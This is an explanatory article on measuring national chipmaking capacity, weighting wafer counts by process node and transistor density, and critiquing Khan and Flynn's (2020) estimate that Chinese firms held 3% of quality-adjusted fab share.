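# Quality-adjusted fab share: measuring national capacity to make advanced chips

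## Wafers, process nodes and the problem with raw capacity

A country's quality-adjusted fab share is its share of the world's chipmaking capacity, with each silicon wafer weighted by how advanced its chips are. A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on such wafers. The raw share is a country's wafer capacity divided by the world's, without this weighting. The two shares can differ widely. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) credited Chinese firms with 15.2% of world capacity by the raw count and 3% by the weighted one. Analysts use these figures mainly to judge which countries can make the chips used for modern artificial intelligence (AI), so it matters what a wafer count includes and leaves out.

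### Wafers and wafer starts

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 200 mm or 300 mm across in most large fabs. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, an overview from the think tank IAPS, lists three broad stages of chip-making: design, fabrication, and assembly, test and packaging. In the fabrication stage, a fab deposits a film on the wafer, prints a pattern on it with light, etches the pattern into the film, and repeats the cycle layer after layer until the wafer carries many copies of one circuit. Each copy consists of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the wires that join them. A saw then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and an AI chip may contain several. Some dies fail because of defects, and the fraction that work is called the yield.

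Capacity statistics count wafers entering production, usually in wafer starts per month. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a study of world fab capacity, defines this unit as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month, so a half-idle fab still counts at full capacity. The OECD also notes that the measure doesn't account for the type of chip, the yield or the size of the die. Two fabs with 50,000 wafer starts a month have the same measured capacity even if one has a yield of 90% and the other 30%, although the first makes three times as many working chips of a given size from the same number of wafers.

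Wafers of different diameters need converting before anyone adds them up. What matters is area, and area grows with the square of the diameter:

(300 mm ÷ 200 mm)² = 2.25

By area, one 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25 wafers of 200 mm, and one wafer of the older 150 mm size counts as 0.56. Suppose one country can start 100,000 wafers of 300 mm a month and another can start 100,000 wafers of 200 mm. A simple wafer count gives each country half the total. After conversion to 200 mm equivalents, the first country has 225,000 units to the second's 100,000, or 69% of the total. The OECD uses 200 mm (8-inch) equivalents, and on that basis a planned memory fab of 200,000 wafers of 300 mm counts as 450,000. Either size works as the common unit, because the choice cancels out when a country's total is divided by the world's. But both totals must use the same unit, or the share will be off by a factor of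 2.25.

### Process nodes and transistor density

A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, labelled with a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means a newer generation with smaller transistors. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, the journalist Samuel Moore explains that the label used to measure two dimensions that were about equal for a long time: the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the flow of current, and half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30%, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and about twice as many fitted on the same silicon.

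In the mid-1990s the two dimensions diverged. Chipmakers shrank gates faster than everything else to gain speed, so the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Heat and leaking current then slowed the shrinking of gates, and engineers improved transistors in other ways, such as straining the silicon or raising part of it into a thin fin. The node labels kept falling. When Intel moved to fins at its 22 nm node in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the wire half-pitch was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide, so none of these dimensions matched the label. Paolo Gargini, a former Intel engineer, told Moore that the number had by then "absolutely no meaning". At the 7 nm node, gates measure 15 nm, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*.

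Labels also don't match between companies. Intel's 10 nm node is comparable to the 7 nm node of the foundries (firms that make chips to other companies' designs), according to the online chip reference WikiChip. Labels can be inconsistent within a single company too. *Nanometer Nonsense*, from the analysis firm TechInsights, describes a Samsung process with a "4" in its name that has the same dimensions as an earlier one with a "5". A weighting based on labels would give the later process a higher weight just because of its name.

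Transistor density is a better guide because it is a physical quantity, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip, in millions (MTr/mm²). At the 7 nm node it is about 100 MTr/mm². The density gains that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, claims for its own nodes show how far the node labels mislead. If the labels were true lengths, density would rise with the square of the ratio of the old label to the new.

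| Step between TSMC nodes | Density gain if the label were a length | Density gain TSMC claims | Speed gain | Power saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm to 7 nm | 5.2 times | 3 times | up to 30% | 55% |
| 5 nm to 3 nm (N3E) | 2.8 times | 1.6 times | about 20% | over 30% |
| 3 nm (N3E) to 2 nm (N2P) | 2.25 times | about 1.2 times | about 18% | about 36% |

These are a manufacturer's own round numbers and probably make the product look better than it is, but they are still well below what one would expect from the labels. The last row matters for current figures because TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in 2025. Weighting wafers by the label alone would overstate the lead of whoever owns the newest fabs.

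Density is also an imperfect measure, because different circuits on the same chip pack differently. The densest part of a logic chip is usually its SRAM, the small, fast memory beside the computing circuits. Moore reports an SRAM array on TSMC's 5 nm process with the equivalent of 286 MTr/mm²; ordinary logic on the same process is sparser. In 2017 Mark Bohr of Intel proposed using a weighted average of two common logic circuits, one simple and one complex, and measuring SRAM separately. The separation has become more important since then. TSMC's first 3 nm process packs logic about 1.6 times as densely as its 5 nm process, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* reports that the SRAM cell shrank by only about 5%. A chip with a lot of on-chip memory therefore gains much less from the new node than the headline density suggests, and a comparison between nodes is sound only if every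 density in it is for the same kind of circuit.

The minimum size of the features a fab can print depends largely on the wavelength of light it uses. Advanced fabs use deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography at 193 nm and, for the most advanced nodes, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography at 13.5 nm. The OECD treats EUV as a requirement at 5 nm and below. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, so export controls on this one product can strongly affect a country's position in any weighted measure.

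### Why denser chips compute more

A transistor uses energy each time it switches, because switching charges or discharges a small electrical capacitance. *FFT, FMM, and Multigrid on the Road to Exascale* (2018) gives the standard equation for the power that this takes:

P = α C V² f

Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency (how many cycles the chip runs per second) and α the fraction of the circuit that switches in a typical cycle. Energy per switch is proportional to C × V². *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) explains that smaller transistors have less capacitance and run at lower voltage, so moving to a smaller node reduces the energy per switch. Because voltage is squared, lowering it saves more energy than lowering capacitance by the same percentage. If a new node cut capacitance by 30% and voltage by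 10%, the energy per switch would fall to 0.7 × 0.9², or about 57% of its old value.

Smaller transistors also switch faster. A designer can use this to get higher speed at the same power or lower power at the same speed, but not both in full, so the speed and power columns in the table are alternatives. A chip with three times the transistors can also hold roughly three times the arithmetic units, and AI can use them in parallel because its calculations consist largely of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another. Keeping the work on one chip helps too, because communication within a chip may be a thousand times faster than between chips and use a hundredth of the energy, according to The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025).

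Power per transistor used to fall as fast as transistor area, a pattern engineers call Dennard scaling, so a chip could carry twice as many transistors in the same space and run no hotter. That ended in the mid-2000s. TSMC's figures, even allowing for salesmanship, suggest that shrinking transistors has still improved energy efficiency significantly since then, though The Economist writes that it has not. But power per transistor now falls more slowly than area. From 16 nm to 7 nm, for example, three times as many transistors, each using 45% of the power, would draw 1.35 times as much power per square millimetre.

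Data movement has improved least. *Exstill* (2026) cites measurements by Jouppi and colleagues, based on three generations of Google's AI chips. Between 45 nm and 7 nm, the energy used by an arithmetic operation fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, and the energy used to read a small block of SRAM fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, but the energy used to reach external memory over a conventional interface did not fall. AI programs move a lot of data, and *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of older nodes, modelled how this affects the value of a new node. From 12 nm to 3 nm, transistor area shrinks to 14% of what it was, but a typical large language model runs at most 2.9 times as fast if the chip's design and memory bandwidth stay fixed. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the speedup is 1.45 times. The article's predictions were close to the measured speedups for most of the AI programs tested, and its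 errors were mostly overestimates.

CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, gave a much larger estimate, with older AI chips bringing costs and delays at least ten times those of state-of-the-art chips. *AI Chips* compares whole chips and includes the cost of electricity, while *Defying Moore* isolates the effect of the node over three generations. The narrower estimate is more relevant to a national share, since a weight on wafers is meant to capture only the node. That estimate implies that transistor density ranks the nodes correctly but exaggerates the differences between them, at least for AI.

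### Logic, memory and the finished AI chip

The discussion so far concerns logic chips, which perform computations. Memory chips store data, and their nodes and densities belong on a separate scale. Each cell of DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer, has one transistor and one capacitor, and the cells form a regular grid. Moore cites a 2018 Samsung DRAM with 200 million cells per square millimetre. An index that counted those transistors as logic would score a 2018 memory wafer twice as high as a wafer of 7 nm processors. This matters for South Korea, where the OECD finds that almost 80% of capacity lies between 6 nm and 22 nm, mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make so much memory.

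An AI chip needs both logic and memory. The logic die sits beside stacks of DRAM dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which have very fast connections to the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American firm Micron make most HBM, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes it as the most expensive component of an AI chip. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one chip, often on a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS and is expanding it to fit more computing power and memory into a single package. Packaging happens after the wafer leaves the fab's main line, so a count of wafer starts doesn't include it.

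### What a raw share hides

A raw share counts a wafer of chips that regulate a washing machine's power supply the same as a wafer of AI processors. Power chips are also important. They have to withstand high voltages and large currents, fabs make many of them on nodes of 180 nm and above, and a car factory that runs short of them stops. But they and AI processors can't substitute for each other, so a raw share that adds them together can mislead readers who want to know about computing.

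Total capacity figures for China and Taiwan hide a large gap in advanced chipmaking. In 2025 the research firm Yole Group put Taiwan at 23% of world foundry capacity and China at 21%. Tom's Hardware's *China could be the world's top semiconductor foundry hub by 2030*, which reported the figures, noted that Yole had not compared the technical level of the fabs. The OECD's data for September 2025, which cover all fabs and not only foundries, break capacity down by chip type. Fabs in China could start 6.28 million wafers a month of power chips and related components, in 200 mm equivalents, against 2.42 million in Taiwan. For logic chips below 20 nm, Taiwan had about four times China's capacity, at 1.55 million wafers a month against 0.39 million. The OECD counts a fab's whole capacity under every type of chip it can make, so the power figures are somewhat high. This affects the advanced logic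 figures much less, because 96% of the fabs in that group make nothing else.

People use figures like these to answer three different questions. A government that licenses exports of chipmaking equipment wants to know who can make advanced chips, and capacity weighted by node is directly relevant to that. An analyst of the AI industry is more likely to ask how many AI chips the capacity can produce, which also depends on die size, yield, how many wafers go to phones and other products, and the supply of HBM and packaging. Others want to know who can build large training clusters, in which many networked AI chips train one model together. Fab location may matter little for this because chips are easy to ship, but whoever builds the cluster must be able to buy, power and connect them. According to Epoch AI, a frontier AI project requires tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

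## The quality-adjusted share of Khan and Flynn (2020)

Khan and Flynn built their measure to show which countries can make advanced chips. In their paper, part of the Brookings Institution's Global China project, they urge the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. They use the fab shares to show how far Chinese firms lagged. The paper appeared in April 2020, but the shares come from the May 2019 edition of the World Fab Forecast, a database published by the industry association SEMI. The shares therefore describe 2019 and include some of chipmakers' plans at the time.

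### Counting transistors

An endnote defines quality-adjusted capacity as the number of transistors manufactured on wafers per month. Written as a share of the world total, the definition becomes:

Quality-adjusted share = Σ(W × A × D) over the country's fabs ÷ Σ(W × A × D) over all fabs

W is the number of wafers a fab can process in a month, A is the area of one wafer, and D is the transistor density of the fab's node. Suppose a fab can process 50,000 300 mm wafers a month, each with an area of about 70,700 mm². At 7 nm, with about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the fab counts for 3.5 × 10¹⁷ transistors a month. At 16 nm, where the density is about a third as high, it counts for 1.2 × 10¹⁷. The calculation includes the rim of the wafer and the dies that fail, but this doesn't affect the shares as long as every fab loses the same fraction.

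The endnote doesn't list the densities or mention wafer diameters. The diameters are probably a minor problem, because a 2021 CSET report based on the same database converts everything to 200 mm equivalents, and Khan and Flynn may well have done the same. The missing densities matter more, because two analysts with the same fab data but different density tables would get different shares. As a result, nobody can reproduce the 3% from the paper alone.

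### Shares by headquarters

Khan and Flynn assign each fab to the country where its owner is headquartered. The last column below, which is not in their paper, divides the adjusted share by the raw share.

| Headquarters | Raw share | Quality-adjusted share | Adjusted ÷ raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 17.4% | 42.8% | 2.46 |
| South Korea | 25.3% | 27.6% | 1.09 |
| United States | 20.9% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
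| Japan | 11.6% | 4.3% | 0.37 |
| China | 15.2% | 3.0% | 0.20 |
| Other | 9.7% | 1.0% | 0.10 |

The weighting moves Taiwan from third place to first and puts China behind Japan, which has less capacity but newer fabs. It hardly changes the American and South Korean shares. The combined share of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States rises from 63.7% to 91.7% of world capacity after the adjustment. Assigning fabs by headquarters rather than location matters a lot for China, whose adjusted share is 6.1% when foreign-owned fabs on its territory count as Chinese.

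The ratio in the last column has a simple meaning, because the two shares differ only in the density factor:

Adjusted share ÷ raw share = the country's average density ÷ the world's average density

The average Taiwanese wafer therefore carried about 2.5 times as many transistors as the world average, and the average Chinese wafer about a fifth as many, so the ratio between Taiwan and China was about 12. CSET's later reports use the rule of thumb that density doubles with each new node, which makes a factor of 12 equivalent to between three and four generations. Khan and Flynn give a roughly similar gap of about three generations between China's best fabs and the state of the art, but the factor of 12 compares national averages, which include a lot of old capacity.

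A country's adjusted share can fall without any decline in its industry, because a leader's gains raise the world total. If Taiwanese firms doubled the density of all their wafers and nothing else changed, the world total would rise from 100 to 142.8 and China's share would fall from 3.0% to 2.1%, even though its fabs would make as many transistors as before.

### Capacity at 16 nm and below

Khan and Flynn repeat the calculation for fabs at 16 nm and below, which they call near-state-of-the-art. The raw figures here are cut-off shares, meaning shares of the wafer capacity at or below a chosen node.

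| Headquarters | Cut-off share, ≤16 nm | Quality-adjusted share, ≤16 nm | Adjusted ÷ raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 18.9% | 52.1% | 2.76 |
| South Korea | 44.3% | 24.2% | 0.55 |
| United States | 25.2% | 19.1% | 0.76 |
| Japan | 7.1% | 2.5% | 0.35 |
| China | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.42 |
| Other | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.63 |

All the Chinese capacity in this table belongs to SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, which had recently introduced a 14 nm node. China's adjusted share of 1.1% is slightly below that of the "other" group, which is mostly research fabs in Italy and Belgium.

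Most of China's 3.0% is capacity between 16 nm and 45 nm, as a comparison of the two tables shows. Taiwanese firms had 52.1% of the world's transistor capacity at 16 nm and below, and 42.8% at all nodes. Their newer capacity can't be larger than their total, so nodes at 16 nm and below accounted for at most 42.8 ÷ 52.1, or 82%, of the world's transistor capacity. China had 1.1% of the capacity at those nodes, which is at most 0.9% of the world total. At least 2.1 points, or about 70% of China's adjusted share, must therefore come from nodes above 16 nm. Very little of that comes from the oldest fabs, since China keeps only 0.2% in the paper's export-control scenario, where it loses everything at 45 nm and below. The 1.1%, or something lower still, is a better estimate of China's share of advanced chipmaking in 2019.

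Another problem is that South Korea's share at 16 nm and below drops from 44.3% to 24.2% after weighting. Much of this capacity makes memory, but a true count of memory transistors would not produce such a drop. The table implies that a Taiwanese wafer carried about five times as many transistors as a South Korean one. If South Korean wafers were typically as dense as Samsung's 2018 DRAM, which had 200 million transistors per square millimetre, Taiwanese wafers would have needed about 1,000 million, more than three times the density of the SRAM on TSMC's 5 nm process.

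Khan and Flynn must therefore have assigned memory wafers a much lower density than their actual one, probably that of logic nodes with similar labels. The Japanese figures support this. All of Japan's capacity at 16 nm and below belonged to a memory venture with American partners, and Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, lists that venture's most advanced node as 15 nm. Its wafers get a relative weight of 0.35, not far from the 0.42 for SMIC's 14 nm logic wafers. For memory, then, the measure reflects how new the node is, despite the endnote's wording about transistors. Because memory is so dense, this is arguably the better choice for comparing countries.

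### Three simplifications and their effect on China

Khan and Flynn acknowledge three simplifications in their estimate. Each of them can change both China's total and the world's, so its effect depends on the relative size of the two errors:

Published share = true share × (China's overcount ÷ the world's overcount)

An overcount of 1.5 means the published total is 1.5 times the true total. If the transistor totals for China and the world are both overcounted by 1.5, China's share is still correct.

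Many fab sites run several nodes, and a breakdown of their capacity is hard to get, so the paper counts all of each site's capacity at the smallest node it supports. This exaggerates the output of every mixed site. It almost certainly raises China's cut-off share at 16 nm, because a single 14 nm line causes the older lines at the same site to be counted too. It could raise or lower the overall 3.0%, because it greatly overcounts both Chinese sites that have 28 nm and much older lines and Taiwanese sites that run 16 nm lines next to 7 nm ones.

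The data include the smallest node planned for a site, even where production at that node has not begun. They include SMIC's 14 nm capacity, for example, much of which Khan and Flynn call aspirational. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) gives a later figure that suggests how much. It puts SMIC's 14 nm capacity at 6,000 wafers a month, or 0.2% of the world's logic capacity at 16 nm and below, with plans for 35,000 wafers, or 1%. Even if the 6,000 are 300 mm wafers that were not converted to 200 mm equivalents, the share would be only 0.45%. That is far below the 2.6% in the 2020 paper, which is a share of a larger total that includes memory.

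Planned nodes inflate Taiwan's total as well. Taiwanese wafers at 16 nm and below have, on average, about 6.5 times the weight of SMIC's 14 nm wafers (2.76 ÷ 0.42). Khan and Flynn date mass production of 7 nm chips to 2018 and of 5 nm chips to 2020, so 7 nm was the best node in mass production when SEMI compiled the data. TSMC claims that 7 nm is three times as dense as 16 nm. Even the rule that density doubles with each node gives only a factor of four for the two steps from 14 nm to 10 nm to 7 nm. The average can reach 6.5 only if a good part of Taiwan's capacity was counted at 5 nm or below, before those nodes were in mass production.

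The size of these errors can be estimated from the published shares. If Taiwanese wafers at 16 nm and below had three times the density of SMIC's, and all other weights stayed the same, Taiwan's adjusted share in that group would fall from 52% to 33%, about level with South Korea's, and China's would rise from 1.1% to 1.5%. China's share across all nodes would rise from 3.0% to 3.9% at most. Removing SMIC's 14 nm capacity instead would reduce that share from 3.0% to 2.1% at the lowest, and making both corrections would give about 2.8%. American and South Korean firms also had plans, and correcting for those would raise China's share a little. Planned nodes therefore distort the ranking at the top much more than they distort the finding that China's share was very small.

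When firms from two countries own a site together, the paper credits each country with half of the site's capacity, whatever the ownership stakes. This lowers China's share when Chinese partners hold the majority and raises it when they hold the minority. For example, if a Chinese firm held 70% of a site with 1% of world capacity, China would get 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.7. With a 30% stake, it would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. Splitting the American and Japanese memory venture equally doesn't change China's share, because it only moves capacity between those two countries.

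The paper's list leaves out yield and idle capacity. Khan and colleagues write that much of China's capacity has low yields and low utilisation. If that was already true in 2019, Chinese firms' share of the world's working transistors was smaller than their share of capacity. Unlike the error from planned nodes, this one has no obvious counterpart in Taiwan to offset it.

### What later work kept

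CSET published two more reports on the subject in January 2021, and neither uses the transistor weighting in its figures for fab capacity. Khan and colleagues count wafers in the November 2020 edition of SEMI's database and group them by type of chip, with a separate category for logic at 45 nm and below. They still split joint ventures equally and keep a version of the smallest-node assumption, since a fab counts in full towards the 45 nm category if it supports, or plans to support, any production in that range.

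Their breakdown by chip type lets readers check the raw share in the 2020 paper. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Chip type | Share of world capacity | Chinese firms' share of that type | Points of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, made by foundries | 28% | 21% | 5.9 |
| Logic, made by firms for their own designs | 6% | 2% | 0.1 |
| Memory | 32% | 8% | 2.6 |
| Analog | 7% | 7% | 0.5 |
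| Optoelectronics (chips that emit or detect light) | 7% | 27% | 1.9 |
| Sensors | 2% | 9% | 0.2 |
| Discretes (single components, such as one power transistor) | 12% | 28% | 3.4 |

China accounts for 14.5 percentage points of the 94% of world capacity in the table, a share of 15.4%, very close to the 15.2% in the 2020 paper. More than a third of China's capacity in the table is for optoelectronics, sensors and discretes. Transistor density means little for these products, and a discrete component may contain only one transistor, yet the formula counts their wafers as if they carried dense circuits. This hardly affects China's adjusted share of 3.0%, because fabs generally make such products on old nodes, and everything above 45 nm contributed only about 0.2 points.

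The memory figure is less reliable. Khan and colleagues explain that part of China's 8% was capacity due to start soon, and Chinese firms sold less than 1% of the world's DRAM in 2019. SEMI expected Chinese-owned memory capacity to grow from almost nothing to 300,000 wafers a month between 2019 and 2021. Including planned capacity makes a raw share overstate current production, just as it does a weighted share.

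In the other report of January 2021, Khan puts China at 20% of world capacity in 2020 by location and adds that foreign companies own more than 40% of the capacity there. That leaves less than 12% for Chinese firms, which is lower than the 15.4% given above, although both reports came from the same research centre. The weighting doesn't correct errors in the wafer count, so starting from 12% and keeping the relative density of 0.20 would give an adjusted share of about 2.4% instead of 3.0%.

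Khan compares cut-offs at 45, 28, 16 and 5 nm instead of using weights, because his subject is where to set export controls. For each cut-off, he estimates how much more a country would pay if it had to rely on chips from older nodes. Compared with using state-of-the-art 5 nm chips, the cost is 25 times as high with a cut-off at 45 nm, 5 times as high at 16 nm, and less than twice as high at 5 nm. This is more useful to a regulator than a single weighted share, since a licence applies to a machine or fab that falls on one side of a cut-off. But which fabs a cut-off includes depends heavily on node labels. The same report lists the Chinese memory maker CXMT at 17 nm, just outside the 16 nm group, and Micron's memory fabs in Taiwan and Japan at 16 nm, just inside it.

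The report's list of advanced fabs also includes TSMC at 3 nm, although its text describes 5 nm as the state of the art, so CSET was evidently still including planned nodes. A better breakdown would have been hard to find because, as the OECD notes, neither SEMI nor its competitor TechInsights divides a fab's wafer starts among the process technologies it runs. Anyone using either database has to assume how mixed fabs split their capacity.

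Later users of SEMI's data have also grouped nodes rather than weighting them. The Federal Reserve (2025) divides capacity in the third quarter of 2023 into nodes of 28 nm and above, 6 to 27 nm, and 5 nm and below, and gives each country's share of each group by fab location. Brown (2024), in a briefing for the research organisation MITRE, covers only the older "legacy" chips and finds that China has 39.3% of the capacity for them. These figures are easier to check than a weighted share because calculating them doesn't require a density table. But they can't be compared directly with the 3%, which is an estimate for Chinese-owned fabs in 2019.

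## What to count and how to weight it

Khan and Flynn's 3% figure depends on which country gets credit for a fab, whether memory counts, whether idle or planned capacity counts, and how much more an advanced wafer is worth than an old one. Another analyst could reasonably make these choices differently. Changing only which country gets credit doubles China's share, a larger change than any correction for planned nodes would make.

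### Headquarters, location or effective control

In an endnote, Khan and Flynn repeat the calculation for China, crediting each fab to the country where it is located rather than to its owner's country.

| China's share in 2019 | By headquarters | By location |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 15.2% | 22.6% |
| Quality-adjusted share | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Cut-off share, ≤16 nm | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Quality-adjusted share, ≤16 nm | 1.1% | 1.2% |

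If Chinese firms owned little capacity abroad, the gap between the columns represents the foreign-owned fabs in China. These had 7.4% of the world's wafer capacity and 3.1% of its transistor capacity, so their average wafer carried about twice as many transistors as one from a Chinese-owned fab. Among the foreign-owned fabs at 45 nm or below, TSMC's was the most advanced at 16 nm, followed by those of SK Hynix at 18 nm, Intel at 20 nm, Samsung at 21 nm, GlobalFoundries at 22 nm and UMC at 28 nm. Only TSMC's fab falls within the 16 nm group, so counting by owner instead of location barely changes China's 2019 share for the most advanced chips (the last row), though it greatly changes the overall weighted share.

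Location is the right basis for estimating what the world would lose if a country's fabs stopped working, because an earthquake or a blockade affects every fab in the area, whoever owns it. Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, estimates that Taiwan had about 85% of the world's capacity for 5 nm logic in 2021, and that China and Taiwan together had about 65% of logic capacity above 16 nm. He expects the United States would lose access to all of this capacity in a war over Taiwan. But his capacity table puts only 67% of 4 and 5 nm logic capacity in Taiwan and nearly all the rest in South Korea, so the 85% figure either covers a narrower group of fabs or is too high.

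The location share is an upper limit on what an invader would gain by seizing the fabs, and for advanced nodes the actual gain would probably be far lower. Hunt points out that fighting could damage the fabs and that the United States and its allies could immediately stop exporting the tools and materials that chipmaking requires.

Owning a fab on home soil is not enough to keep it running. In 2018 the United States imposed strict export controls on Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, while it was installing equipment in a new $6 billion fab. American and Dutch equipment suppliers immediately withdrew their support staff, and the company halted operations, according to Khan and Flynn. Both bases would credit this fab to China, but foreign governments could stop it. No published share measures effective control in this sense. An analyst can approximate it by marking the fabs that need foreign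 parts, software or service staff to keep operating, and showing the share with and without those fabs.

Questions about sanctions usually require counting capacity by both owner and location. In one of Khan and Flynn's scenarios, equipment controls eliminate Chinese firms' capacity at 45 nm and below but spare foreign-owned fabs in China. China's quality-adjusted share falls from 6.1% to 3.3% by location and from 3.0% to 0.2% by headquarters. Foreign companies own nearly all of the remaining 3.3%, so a reader who saw only the location figures would greatly underestimate the controls' effect on Chinese firms.

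The headquarters basis suits questions about companies, such as who earns the profits, who has the manufacturing know-how and who decides where to build next. It is a poor guide to what a country could use in an emergency. Hunt finds that Intel, Micron and Analog Devices, the leading American makers of logic, memory and analog chips, had only 29% of their combined capacity in the United States, and Micron alone had 21%. Ownership doesn't guarantee access either. In 2021 Intel had considerable capacity at its 10 nm node, but it made only its own chips there, and American companies without fabs depended on TSMC and Samsung for leading-edge logic.

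The safest practice is to record the owner and location of every fab, with ownership stakes for joint ventures. Readers can then add up a country's share by owner or by location, or recalculate it to answer a different question.

### Logic alone or memory as well

Memory makes up so much of the world's wafer capacity that including it can change how countries rank. The table below gives shares by location in 2021, calculated from the wafer counts in Hunt's appendix, which come from SEMI's database. NAND flash is the type of memory that keeps data when the power is off.

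| Location | Logic | DRAM | NAND flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 36.0% | 24.1% | 3.8% | 24.6% |
| South Korea | 7.8% | 50.3% | 27.1% | 21.8% |
| China | 22.1% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 20.5% |
| Japan | 6.8% | 6.2% | 34.8% | 14.5% |
| United States | 13.2% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 8.3% |

Counting memory almost triples South Korea's share and moves Japan from well below the United States to well above it.

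A node cut-off doesn't exclude memory, because memory makers also use small nodes. Counting memory can raise a country's share even though its ability to make processors is the same. In the same data, South Korea had 9.4% of the world's logic capacity at 16 nm and below. Adding DRAM capacity at those nodes raises its share to 29.5%. Weighting by transistors can raise it further. If each DRAM wafer counts as two logic wafers, roughly the ratio between Samsung's 2018 DRAM and 7 nm logic, South Korea's share reaches 37%.

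Memory fabs can't easily switch to making processors. The OECD finds that more than 88% of fabs that make DRAM or NAND flash produce no other type of chip, and it describes both memory fabs and advanced logic fabs as highly specialised. It concludes that comparing countries' capacity by node alone is not meaningful.

Flash memory is also hard to place on a nanometre scale because its makers now stack memory cells vertically. Hunt classifies flash capacity by the number of layers, such as 128 or 176, since a chip with more layers holds more data in the same area. Any choice of an equivalent node for this capacity is somewhat arbitrary.

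Memory is still worth measuring because AI chips depend on it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that for HBM, capacity, yield and packaging are as important as the processor die. Epoch AI likewise lists HBM as a supply chokepoint separate from TSMC's fabs. Because an AI chip needs both logic dies and HBM, a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. A country with enough logic dies for 100,000 chips but enough HBM for only 40,000 can make 40,000 chips from its own supplies. Adding logic and memory wafers together hides this limit, so it is better to report separate logic and memory shares. Ideally the memory share would cover HBM alone, because a fab that makes ordinary DRAM doesn't necessarily have the equipment or skill to stack it.

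Memory and logic chips also differ in how easily a buyer can change suppliers. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the US government's CHIPS Program Office, explains in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that memory chips follow common industry standards, so the products of the three main DRAM makers are roughly interchangeable. Leading-edge logic chips are custom products, and a company can't simply send the same design to another foundry. Adding up the capacity of several allied countries is therefore more informative for memory than for logic. Even if allies together held 60% of logic capacity, a customer who lost access to one country's fabs might not be able to move to another's.

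The performance of analog and discrete chips doesn't directly follow the nanometre scale, as the Hoover Institution's *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2023) explains, so a density weight undervalues these chips. An analyst interested in computing can leave them out, but one interested in cars or power grids needs a measure that isn't based on nodes.

### Installed, used or planned capacity

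Installed capacity is what a fab could process at full operation. Used capacity is what it actually processes, and an estimate of working chips has to account for yield as well:

Working output = installed wafers × utilisation × yield

Suppose two fabs can each start 50,000 wafers a month at the same node. One runs at 90% utilisation with a 90% yield, so it makes as many working chips each month as 40,500 defect-free wafers would contain. The other runs at 60% utilisation with a 50% yield, which is equivalent to 15,000 defect-free wafers. A share based on installed capacity counts the two fabs equally, although the first makes 2.7 times as many working chips.

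Used capacity is the right choice for estimating how many chips a country makes now, but it is a bad measure of what the country is able to make, because utilisation depends on demand. If phone sales slump and a fab cuts production by a third, the country's used capacity falls, but its engineers and machines can still do what they did before. Installed capacity is a better measure of ability, adjusted for yield where a credible estimate exists.

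A country with unused lines at the right node may still be years from making a given chip on them. In the ChinaTalk interview, Kim says that qualifying a chip at a new fab takes two to three years. He separates capacity from capability, meaning the knowledge of how to make a particular product. He recalls a supply-chain manager at the chip designer Qualcomm asking him whether the market had slack capacity. It didn't, but Kim adds that the manager would also have needed a fab able to make the product.

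Planned capacity is a forecast, since Hunt estimates that a fab takes two to four years to build, equip and bring up to full output, and companies can cancel or delay projects in the meantime. Including it can change national comparisons substantially. In the OECD's data for September 2025, the United States had 54% as much advanced logic capacity in production as Taiwan. If every fab announced or under construction is completed, that rises to 72%. The comparison for memory would change even more. The United States was not among the top five locations for DRAM and NAND flash in 2025, but its planned capacity was 1.71 million wafers a month, in 200 mm equivalents, second only to South Korea's 2.36 million.

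The OECD reports capacity in production separately from upcoming capacity, and anyone publishing a weighted share should do the same. Adding the two is especially risky in a weighted measure, because planned fabs tend to use newer nodes and so get high weights.

### The choice of weight

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weight matters. Country A makes 90,000 wafers a month at a density of 10 million transistors per square millimetre and 10,000 at 100 million. Country B makes 20,000 a month at 10 million and 40,000 at 200 million. A wafer sells for $3,000 at the lowest density, $10,000 at the middle one and $18,000 at the highest. The last column gives A's share if its 10,000 advanced wafers are only planned.

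| Weight | A's total | B's total | A's share | A's share without its advanced wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw share) | 100,000 wafers | 60,000 wafers | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Transistor density | 1.9 million units | 8.2 million units | 18.8% | 9.9% |
| Cut-off at a density of 100 million | 10,000 wafers | 40,000 wafers | 20.0% | 0% |
| Wafer price | $370 million | $780 million | 32.2% | 25.7% |

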